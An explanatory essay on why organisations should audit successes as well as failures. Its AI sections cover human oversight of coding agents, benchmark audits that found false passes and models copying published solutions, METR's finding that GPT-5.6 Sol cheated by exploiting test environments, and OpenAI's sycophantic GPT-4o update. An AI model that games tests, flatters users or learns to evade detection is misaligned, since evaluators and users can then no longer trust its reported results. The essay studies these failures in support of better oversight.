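At the start of 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission before each action unless users changed its settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published that February, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other software built on the company's models. Blockchain News reported that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced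 users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

These figures are more consistent with people changing how they check than with people deciding to stop. A user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse a bad one before it happens. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting is her main way to stop it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users interrupted more often when something seemed unusual, as we would hope from someone who steps in only when needed.

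The figures don't show whether this supervision works. A user may interrupt to add an instruction rather than correct an error, and the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors users missed. People who disliked the tool may also have stopped using it before their 750th session. Anthropic thought the gradual change suggested steadily growing trust, but it added, in a passage that The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, that some users may simply have been adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

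People who approve each action in advance may not check much to begin with. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests and that manual review can become habitual. Most of the requests were probably for routine commands, so a careful user might approve just as many. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the weaknesses of manual review, because it was explaining why manual approval was no longer the default on most of its plans. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that users sometimes tune out repeated requests and interrupt only slightly more on complex tasks than on simple ones, although complex tasks presumably give them more to catch.

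### Checks that miss the fault

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. Several had done so deliberately, checking important work but letting minor work through, or skipping checks when they were short of time. Others noticed only afterwards that they had done it. One participant examined the AI's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

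The researchers then asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed, producing a false pass. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had usable results.

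Few of the misses came from not checking at all. Participants did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they tested something connected with the task's particular requirements in only 40. They produced evidence that exposed the fault in 35 cases and noticed it in 30. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again could not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have. Participants who missed a fault and rated their confidence put it at 4 out of 5 or higher in 79 per cent of cases.

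Studies that count minutes, clicks or comments can therefore overstate how well people oversee AI. They can also understate it, since participants who fixed a hidden fault spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps reading or thinking.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden fault came straight after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. One success should not have mattered so much if people had been learning how reliable the agent was. A user who thinks it equally likely that the agent gets one task in ten wrong or one in two expects a fault 30 per cent of the time. She should raise that to 43 per cent after a failure, then lower it only to 39 after a success. The drop in the experiment looks more like fading attention than a revised estimate. But the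 second group had only six people, and the researchers called the result suggestive.

### Which work people choose to recheck

People who can't check everything have to choose what to check, and under result-triggered oversight they would check the bad results. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experienced graders in computer science and psychology to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most of them began by re-marking every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

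When they discussed better approaches, all four groups suggested checking answers with no marks or full marks, because they expected the AI to do worse on those. This resembles Taylor's advice to flag exceptions at both ends and goes against the idea that overseers naturally leave good results alone. Some participants preferred to check students who had narrowly failed, or the answers that were easiest or most fun to mark.

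But one grader who concentrated on answers with full marks felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another, who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, found the work more satisfying. So even people who know where errors are likely may avoid looking for marks that are too high, because correcting them hurts somebody. The graders had almost no experience of AI marking, so we can't know from the workshops whether they would have kept checking the top marks after a few months.

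Checkers can also hand the checking to AI. In the programming experiment, some participants asked the agent that had written the code to test it. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models the same temptation among scientists who review papers for journals. Suppose a scientist loses 2 in time and trouble by accepting an invitation to review and gains 5 in reputation by submitting a good report. If AI can produce a report that looks 30 per cent as good as a real one, submitting it gains her only 1.5, so she declines if she doesn't intend to read the paper. At 40 per cent the gain is 2, and scientists who don't intend to read the paper start to accept. As AI improves further, some scientists who used to read the papers stop. The editor receives more reports, but a smaller share of them come from people who read the paper. These results follow from Hakobyan's assumptions and are not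 evidence of how reviewers actually behave.

### Telling warranted trust from habit

A simple example shows why approval rates can't settle the matter. A reviewer sees 100 changes to a program each month, comments on every fault she finds and approves everything else. By July, either the AI has improved and she has sensibly cut back her checking, or its code is no better and she has become careless:

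| | Faulty changes | Faults found | Changes approved | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 | 27 | 73 | 3 |
| July, with better code | 15 | 12 | 88 | 3 |
| July, with careless review | 30 | 15 | 85 | 15 |

Approvals rise and comments fall in both versions of July. Someone who looked only at approvals might suspect the sensible reviewer, who approves more. The last column distinguishes the two versions, but filling it in requires someone else to examine a random sample of the approved changes. Yu and colleagues had approvals and comments but no such sample. Later bug reports could partly replace the sample, although bugs in recent changes have had less time to appear.

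Researchers can also plant faults, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, so that every reviewer faces the same ones. This shows what share of the faults a reviewer finds, but not whether she checks too little, because a sensible reviewer also finds a smaller share when faults are rare. In the example, she finds 90 per cent in January and 80 per cent in July, when the code is better. To judge whether she checks enough, researchers also need to know how common real faults are and how much harm a missed one does.

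An experiment could isolate habit more directly. Researchers would truthfully tell two groups of reviewers that one change in ten is faulty. One group would review five sound changes and the other fifty, and then both would get the same planted fault. Both groups already know the fault rate, so the second group would learn nothing more about it from the longer run of successes. If that group found the fault less often, habit or boredom would explain the difference, much as the near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments made people feel safer without changing the risk. Researchers could also switch to a weaker AI and tell the reviewers. Reviewers whose trust rests on evidence should then check more, while those who approve out of habit may not.

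The existing studies suggest that people check less partly for good reason and partly out of habit. Users who save their checking for important work, or interrupt when something looks odd, roughly follow Lijo's formula. Habit better explains the participants who were confident in code they had barely tested, and perhaps those whose attention faded after one success. But no study of people at work has measured how many faults went unnoticed over time, so nobody can say how much of the fall in checking is a mistake.

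Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even warranted trust can do harm later, because people who stop doing the work lose the skills they need to check it. Some of the programming results fit this argument. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while people who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did. But these figures compare different people, not the same people before and after they came to rely on AI, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may train AI on the judgements of inattentive overseers, which would reinforce the faults they let through.

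A reviewer's own experience rarely justifies much trust. If she checks some changes carefully and finds no faults, she can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault rate is below about three divided by the number she checked. The typical reviewer in Yu and colleagues' study had made 17 reviews. Even if all of those changes had been sound, the fault rate could still have been as high as 16 per cent. In Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show that errors are rare enough to skip checking. Few users will do that themselves, so most of their trust has to rest on tests that other people have run.

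## Which AI test results get audited?

Most people who trust AI rely on tests that others have run, so it matters who checks those tests and which results they check. Tests of AI coding ability are a good case to study because researchers audited several of them in 2026.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that are marked automatically. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, each task gives a model a real software project and a report of a problem in it. The model must write a fix that passes every marking test, without seeing the tests. They come from the change that originally solved the problem.

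If a test is too strict, correct fixes fail. If it is too lenient, incomplete fixes pass, and these are false passes. Suppose a model passes P of N tasks, A of those passes are false, and B of its failures should have been passes. Its true success rate is

(P − A + B) / N

Auditors who examine only failures can find results wrongly marked as failures but not those wrongly marked as passes, so their corrections can only raise the score. If they examine only passes, their corrections can only lower it.

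### OpenAI's two audits

In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had chosen from the 1,699 in SWE-bench to exclude unfair ones. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wondered whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and asked at least six software engineers to review each one.

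The auditors found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of the tasks they examined, or 82 tasks. In 49 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the description left out, and the other seven had assorted problems.

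The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks that o3 found hardest. If the other 362 tasks were sound, 16.4 per cent of all tasks would be flawed. Starting with failures was an efficient way to find overly strict tests, because when a good model keeps failing a task, the tests may be too strict. But lenient tests make tasks easier to pass, so many tasks with lenient tests would never have entered the sample.

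OpenAI also investigated some surprising passes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to release notes from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. All the models could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, so their training data had probably included them.

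OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark but did not estimate how many passes depended on remembered answers. A remembered fix is poor evidence that the model could solve a new task, even if the fix works.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and then audited that too, after the best success rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

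This audit covered both kinds of error, but not equally. The human reviewers thought lenient tests were the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents thought so in 4.1 per cent, the largest difference between the two reviews. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are little help in finding lenient tests, and neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged. The true number of lenient tests could therefore be higher.

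According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the outside benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already examined passing results on SWE-Bench Pro and dropped the test from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Researchers at the AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI then tried to fix the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89:

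| Main defect | Effect | Tasks repaired or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty marking software or test environment | Correct fixes fail | 247 |
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | Correct fixes fail | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct fixes fail | 15 |
| Tests leave part of the work unchecked | Incomplete fixes pass | 34 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | Task is too easy | 22 |
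| Other | – | 21 |

Defects that made correct fixes fail account for 403 of the 480 tasks, and defects that helped models account for 56. The researchers searched harder for the first kind, so these counts don't show that it is seven times as common. They ran four combinations of model and software on every task, and an AI judge decided whether the model or the task was to blame for each failure. No judge reviewed the passes in the same way to see whether each fix was complete, though an AI agent did compare every task's instructions with its tests, partly to find behaviour that no test checked.

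The researchers also treated the two problems differently after finding them. If a test required something unstated, they usually added it to the instructions, and a second engineer confirmed that someone working only from the new text could pass. If a test was too lenient, they nearly always dropped the task, because the engineers did not write new tests. In one of the dropped tasks, a model could pass with a storage function that did nothing.

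The researchers were stricter about copying. One leading model had taken published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still passed only 237 of them when they blocked the site. The new version of the benchmark cuts off internet access while the model works and grades each fix in a clean copy of the project. Dan and colleagues also describe another team's repair of the same benchmark. When that team blocked copying, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

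On the repaired benchmark, the best system passes 99.4 per cent of the tasks. Scores rose partly because the repair fixed tasks that nobody could reasonably have passed before. But the 99.4 per cent also includes any wrong solutions that lenient tests accept, and a repair that starts from failures will tend to leave those tests in place.

### TestJack

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, published in October, did the opposite and audited only passes. They took 4,487 fixes by Claude, GPT and Gemini models that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks, and gave each one to an AI agent running on GPT-5.5. The agent works in five steps:

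1. It makes three copies of the project, one with the model's fix, one with the benchmark's own reference solution and one with no fix. Any official test that passes with no fix proves nothing.
2. It splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
3. It searches the model's fix for code that the tests never run, for signs that the fix satisfies the tests without doing the job, and for ordinary faults.
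4. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test. The reference solution must pass this test and the model's fix must fail it.
5. It reports what is wrong and which requirement the fix breaks.

A second AI agent then reads the new tests alongside the task description and discards any that check for something the description doesn't require. A pass counts as refuted if the fix fails at least one of the remaining tests.

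One task was to make a music server store the names of each album's image files. GPT-5.6 Sol's fix collected the names but never created the database column to hold them. The only official test checked whether the names were collected. The agent's new test showed that the column was missing.

The agents refuted 1,545 of the 4,487 passes, or 34.4 per cent. This lowered the success rate over all 8,862 attempts from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent.

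| Benchmark | Attempts | Passes | Passes refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

The total depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80 per cent of the refuted passes. Without it, the agents refuted 18.6 per cent of passes, which lowered the success rate from 62.4 to 50.8 per cent. DeepSWE used handwritten tests to avoid weak ones.

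The benchmarks with the highest success rates had the smallest share of refuted passes, the opposite of what we would expect if the highest scores were the most misleading. Harder tasks tend to have more requirements, so a model can get more wrong and a test can miss more. But this comparison covers only five benchmarks, with different mixes of models, and it doesn't show what happens as developers push up scores on any one of them.

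The study's main limitation is that AI did the auditing. Yao and colleagues discuss several cases in detail but don't report how often human engineers would agree with the refutations. But each refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun.

The agents also had to deal with vague task descriptions. In one task, the reference solution followed one reading of an ambiguous instruction, and all 30 audited fixes followed the other. Yao and colleagues don't count such cases as false passes. If a description only implies a requirement and most models leave it out, they fault the description. Some of those requirements may have been clear enough, and the models may have skipped them because no test rewarded the extra work.

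The cheaper version of TestJack writes extra tests for each task in advance and audits a few randomly chosen passes in depth. It then takes every test that caught a fault and runs it on all the other passes for the same task. On three of the benchmarks it cost about $4,000, which was 85 per cent less than the full audit. It found 72.4 per cent of the passes that the full audit had refuted, but the full audit had accepted about half of the 1,863 passes it refuted. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague descriptions. The cheaper version's results imply that 64 per cent of the passes on those benchmarks are false, compared with 43 per cent for the full audit. Nobody has settled the disagreement by having people check the disputed passes.

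### The same benchmark from both sides

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) did nearly the reverse of TestJack. They asked two AI models whether each task's tests demanded more than its description did. On tasks that earlier human audits or results had settled, the models caught 89 per cent of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the fair ones. They flagged 23 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

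Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, then re-marked 2,186 failed fixes from the 30 best entries on the benchmark's leaderboard. Of these, 61 per cent now passed, which would add 33 to 60 tasks to each entry's score, or up to 12 percentage points.

Loosened tests can also let bad fixes through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed fixes then passed, so some of the 61 per cent are probably wrong.

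Aggarwal and Hu also cite SWE-ABS, which strengthened the same benchmark's tests instead. The stronger tests rejected about 20 per cent of the passes by the same 30 leading entries. If an entry passes 400 of the 500 tasks, its score is 80 per cent. An audit of its failures that added 45 passes would raise the score to 89 per cent, while an audit of its passes that removed one in five would lower it to 64 per cent. Applying both corrections gives 73 per cent. A company that paid for only the first audit could publish 89 per cent even if every correction in that audit was right.

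AI companies have a reason to prefer audits of failures, but OpenAI abandoned both benchmarks instead of claiming higher scores. Failures also attract more attention than false passes, although a false pass is often easier to prove. Aggarwal and Hu point out that one wrong fix that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, whereas a fix that fails may simply be wrong.

### How to count a model that cheats

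Some evaluators routinely examine good results. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Before counting a success, METR checks whether the model cheated by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden method.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The model's time horizon therefore depends mostly on how one counts the runs in which it cheated:

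| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

Accepting every pass without checking would have made the reported figure at least 24 times as high. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as the result for Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6.

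METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. All three figures would be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the general trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

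METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

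### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its chatbot model GPT-4o that had done well in tests, then withdrew it within days. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

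The scores that OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

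The company then ran automated tests on the new version, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked to the model too, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

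OpenAI launched an update with good figures despite a few testers' misgivings, citing the positive response from users. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B tests more weight than the testers' concerns. As at Texas City, people had noticed a problem, but good figures weakened the response. OpenAI describes a choice between launching and holding back, but doesn't mention trying to find out what was bothering the testers before it decided.

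The user ratings were also a weak check on this update. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then appears as an improvement in the A/B test. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, so they could notice a problem that the ratings could not reveal.

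OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and will add tests for sycophancy. It is hard to judge from this one case how much weight a vague misgiving deserves, because the company does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they often had, their unease was a weak reason to cancel this launch, but still a good reason to delay it for a few days and ask them what they had noticed.

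## What happens when successes are checked as hard as failures?

OpenAI's testers noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update, but no company rule required anyone to investigate a launch with good metrics. Some organizations do have such rules, and researchers have tested a few of them.

### Reviewing what went well

The US Army developed the *after-action review*, in which the people who carried out a task work out together what happened and why. NHS England's *After action review* (2015) recommends one after any unexpected outcome, good or bad.

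Reviews often focus on failures. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, found this in an elite Israeli army unit and tested an alternative on two companies totaling 98 soldiers learning to navigate. Each soldier memorized a route and then walked it alone without a map, trying to reach about five points as fast as he could. After each exercise, he spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with a commander. Commanders in one company asked only about problems, while those in the other also asked about decisions that had worked.

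These are the average scores in the next three exercises, which got harder each time:

| Exercise | Reviewed failures only | Reviewed failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

The company that reviewed its successes improved by 30 points, while the other improved by 17, though both companies' reviews took almost the same time.

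The evidence is weaker than those gains suggest. The company that also reviewed its successes started eight points behind, so it had more room to improve, and its average over the three exercises was slightly lower (62.2 against 63.8). The difference in improvement was borderline statistically significant. Ellis and Davidi also had to assign whole companies to each kind of review, so a better commander or keener soldiers could explain the result. The army would not allow a group that reviewed only successes or a group with no reviews.

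The interviews gave a clearer result. Ellis and Davidi asked ten soldiers from each company to explain one success and one failure. At first the soldiers gave about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. After one company had used the new reviews for a week, its soldiers gave 7.3 causes for a success, while those in the other company still gave 4.0. When the second company adopted the reviews, its figure rose to 7.1.

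A longer list of causes is not necessarily more accurate. But some soldiers attributed a success to luck, such as finding two of the points by chance. A commander could not learn this from the score, and knowing it tells him not to count on the soldier finding the points next time.

Reviews also do little good if nobody acts on them. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project and realized the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again. The article argues that reviews disappoint in most companies, and reviewing successes as well would not solve that problem.

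### Near misses in the air

Airlines put a lot of effort into investigating events that ended safely. According to Risk & Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management*, most flight safety investigators work for airlines, where they assess reports of minor incidents and near misses, and few ever examine wreckage.

The international definition that airlines use, quoted by Georgetown University, covers any occurrence, other than an accident, that affected or could have affected safety. A pilot can therefore report an event without judging how close it came to disaster. People made that judgement badly in the experiments on near misses. Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson (2015) write in *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety* that health care makes too little use of near misses because staff don't report them and the term has no clear definition.

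Airlines learn from near misses selectively. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) asked whether American airlines could keep getting safer when accidents had become rare. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only if there were obvious signs of serious danger. Madsen told the newspaper that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that those they considered benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

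Some of those near misses may have been benign, so airlines may have been right to spend less time on them. To find out, researchers would need to know how many later accidents began with the kind of event airlines had dismissed.

In a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, the same three researchers advised managers to review projects that were going well, because a near miss is easy to mistake for a success. They also suggested asking what would have happened if conditions had been slightly worse.

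The organizational psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues had made a similar suspicion of success part of a broader theory of *high-reliability organizations*, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. One habit they identified was a *preoccupation with failure*. People there treat a small lapse as a possible sign of a larger problem and worry that a long run of success will make them careless.

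Researchers chose the organizations for their good records, so the evidence for this theory has the opposite weakness to the evidence from disaster inquiries. Organizations that had accidents may have worried just as much. Nancy Leveson, who reanalysed the Black Hawk shootdown, also objects that reliability is not the same as safety. A drug pump that always delivers exactly the dose a nurse enters is reliable, but it will deliver a fatal dose if she enters one.

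### Studying ordinary work

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, argued that people should study success for its own sake. If one operation in 10,000 goes wrong, investigators who study only failures ignore the other 9,999. He used the term *Safety-I* for the traditional aim that as few things as possible should go wrong, and proposed adding *Safety-II*, the aim that as many things as possible should go right. In his view, work usually succeeds because people adjust it to the conditions they face, and the same kind of adjustment occasionally causes a failure, so investigators have to watch everyday work to understand either.

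Watching ordinary startups at BP's Texas City refinery would probably have exposed the overfilling, but an observer would also have needed a reason to object. Those startups had ended safely, so they counted as successes. A departure from procedure isn't reason enough, because F-16 squadrons in northern Iraq also departed from procedure and their workaround made flying safer. An observer can tell a useful adjustment from a dangerous one only with a standard that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the range of liquid levels the tower's gauge could measure.

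In her 2020 paper *Safety III*, Leveson criticized Safety-II and argued that Hollnagel's Safety-I was a caricature, because engineers in fields such as aviation and defence had for decades looked for hazards before anything went wrong. The psychologist Dominic Cooper wrote in a 2022 critique that there was little evidence that Safety-II made work safer. Hollnagel did not propose cutting accident investigations to pay for Safety-II, and Cooper's objection is a good reason not to, but it is a weaker reason not to watch a few startups.

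### Audits by lottery

The evidence for random audits is stronger. In 2003 Brazil's federal audit office began choosing municipalities by lottery and examining how they had spent federal money. It holds the draws in public, together with the national lottery. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spends a week or two in each municipality, reading the accounts and checking that roads, schools and services exist. A municipality with a spotless reputation is as likely to be audited as a notorious one in the same state.

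In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2017), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities on their first audit with others that had been audited before. A lottery had chosen both groups, so any consistent difference between them should come from the earlier audit. Auditors found 7.9 per cent fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities that had been audited before, but no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed documents.

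Avis and colleagues estimated that each audit saved about 355,000 reais a year per municipality. The estimate assumes that the amount stolen fell in proportion to the number of corrupt acts, but a mayor could also steal larger sums less often.

Fear of the law seems to explain most of the effect. An earlier audit raised the chance of a later police operation or conviction by about 20 per cent. News of audits also spread. In places with a local AM radio station, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent for each additional neighbouring municipality that had been audited. Corruption had therefore probably fallen in some of the comparison municipalities too, so the 7.9 per cent may be an underestimate.

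The threat of an audit can reduce waste and corruption by itself. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment in which the audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of their purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.

Avis and colleagues tested whether mayors had learned to hide corruption instead of giving it up, and found no support for this. They contrast Brazil with Puerto Rico, where politicians could predict when auditors would come. Reports published there just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily.

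Avis and colleagues show that audits chosen at random, without regard to results, can change behaviour even when a municipality's chance of being audited during a mayor's term is only 9 to 26 per cent. Random audits may not catch more corruption than audits of the most suspicious towns, a comparison the study did not make.

People can still game a random audit if they know which evidence the auditors will use. Suppose auditors at the eye clinic picked patients at random but checked only that staff had recorded a reason for each stopped clock. Staff would soon record a reason every time. The auditors would learn more by phoning the patients, just as the Brazilian auditors visited the schools.

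### How many successes to check

A small random sample is often enough to discover that false passes exist. If a share p of successes are false, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, an organization needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The second column of this table assumes that the checker recognizes every false pass she examines. The third assumes that she recognizes half, a higher share than the programmers recognized when they checked an AI agent's code.

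| Share of successes that are false | Checks needed | Checks needed if she recognizes half |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 199 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| One third | 8 | 17 |

The rate in the last row is close to the one TestJack's AI auditors reported across five coding benchmarks. An organization with that problem could find it in an afternoon if its checkers know what to look for.

At the eye clinic, 130 of the 930 recorded successes were false passes. An auditor who checked 20 of the 930 at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false pass, and would have found about three on average. Three is too few to estimate the proxy gap well, but enough to justify checking more files.

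Rare false successes are harder to find in a small group. If an organization has only 100 successes and three are false, it has to check 63 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Checking successes also takes time away from checking failures. In the earlier example of a board with a hundred clinics, 17 reported bad figures and eight of those had a real problem. With 17 visits a quarter, the board can go to every clinic with a bad figure and find all eight. If it checked successes as hard as failures by choosing 17 clinics at random, it would expect to find 1.7 troubled clinics. If it moved two visits to clinics with good figures, it would find about one fewer troubled clinic a quarter.

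The board would lose nothing if staff at troubled clinics had learned to disguise their figures, but it can't tell from the figures whether they have. At two visits a quarter, the 29 checks in the table would take more than three and a half years. The board would do better to check a few patient files from each clinic, which is much cheaper than a visit, and save most of its visits for the clinics with bad figures.

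### Results that look too good

An organization can also check its successes selectively, starting with the least plausible. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, did this with hedge funds after Bernard Madoff's investment business collapsed in 2008. Madoff had reported steady profits for years while paying old investors with new investors' money.

In March 2011 Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, told the House Financial Services Committee (2011) that his staff were looking for anyone who steadily beat the market by 3 per cent. That December, the SEC (2011) announced cases against three firms and six people as part of its Aberrational Performance Inquiry. The SEC used software to compare each fund's returns with its investment strategy and other benchmarks, and staff looked further into returns that didn't fit. Officials described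 most of the returns in these cases as "too good to be true".

In one case, the SEC alleged that the manager of a fund with reported assets of $844 million had given two brokers invented prices for some of its investments. The brokers passed these on to the outside firm that valued the fund and to its auditor. If the allegation was right, both outside checks depended on figures the manager had supplied, and only someone who doubted the result would have had a reason to check where those figures came from.

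The inquiry's successes are hard to measure. The SEC announced the cases it brought but not how many funds it had investigated and cleared. The invented prices also dated from 2008, so the software did not stop that scheme while it was under way.

Checking successes as hard as failures accomplishes little if the checkers can't recognize a false success. Lack of attention was only part of the problem with Madoff. An SEC official told the same hearing that the agency had spent a significant amount of time examining him, but Khuzami said it had lacked people who understood the options trading Madoff claimed to do.

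Looking for improbable success also means investigating honest people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 funds falsify their returns, and screening software flags 15 of those and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Of the 64 funds flagged, 49 are honest. Financier Worldwide's *SEC aberrational performance inquiry using data-driven tools to uncover adviser misconduct* said that the SEC's initiative raised "troubling issues" for managers who had honestly beaten the market.

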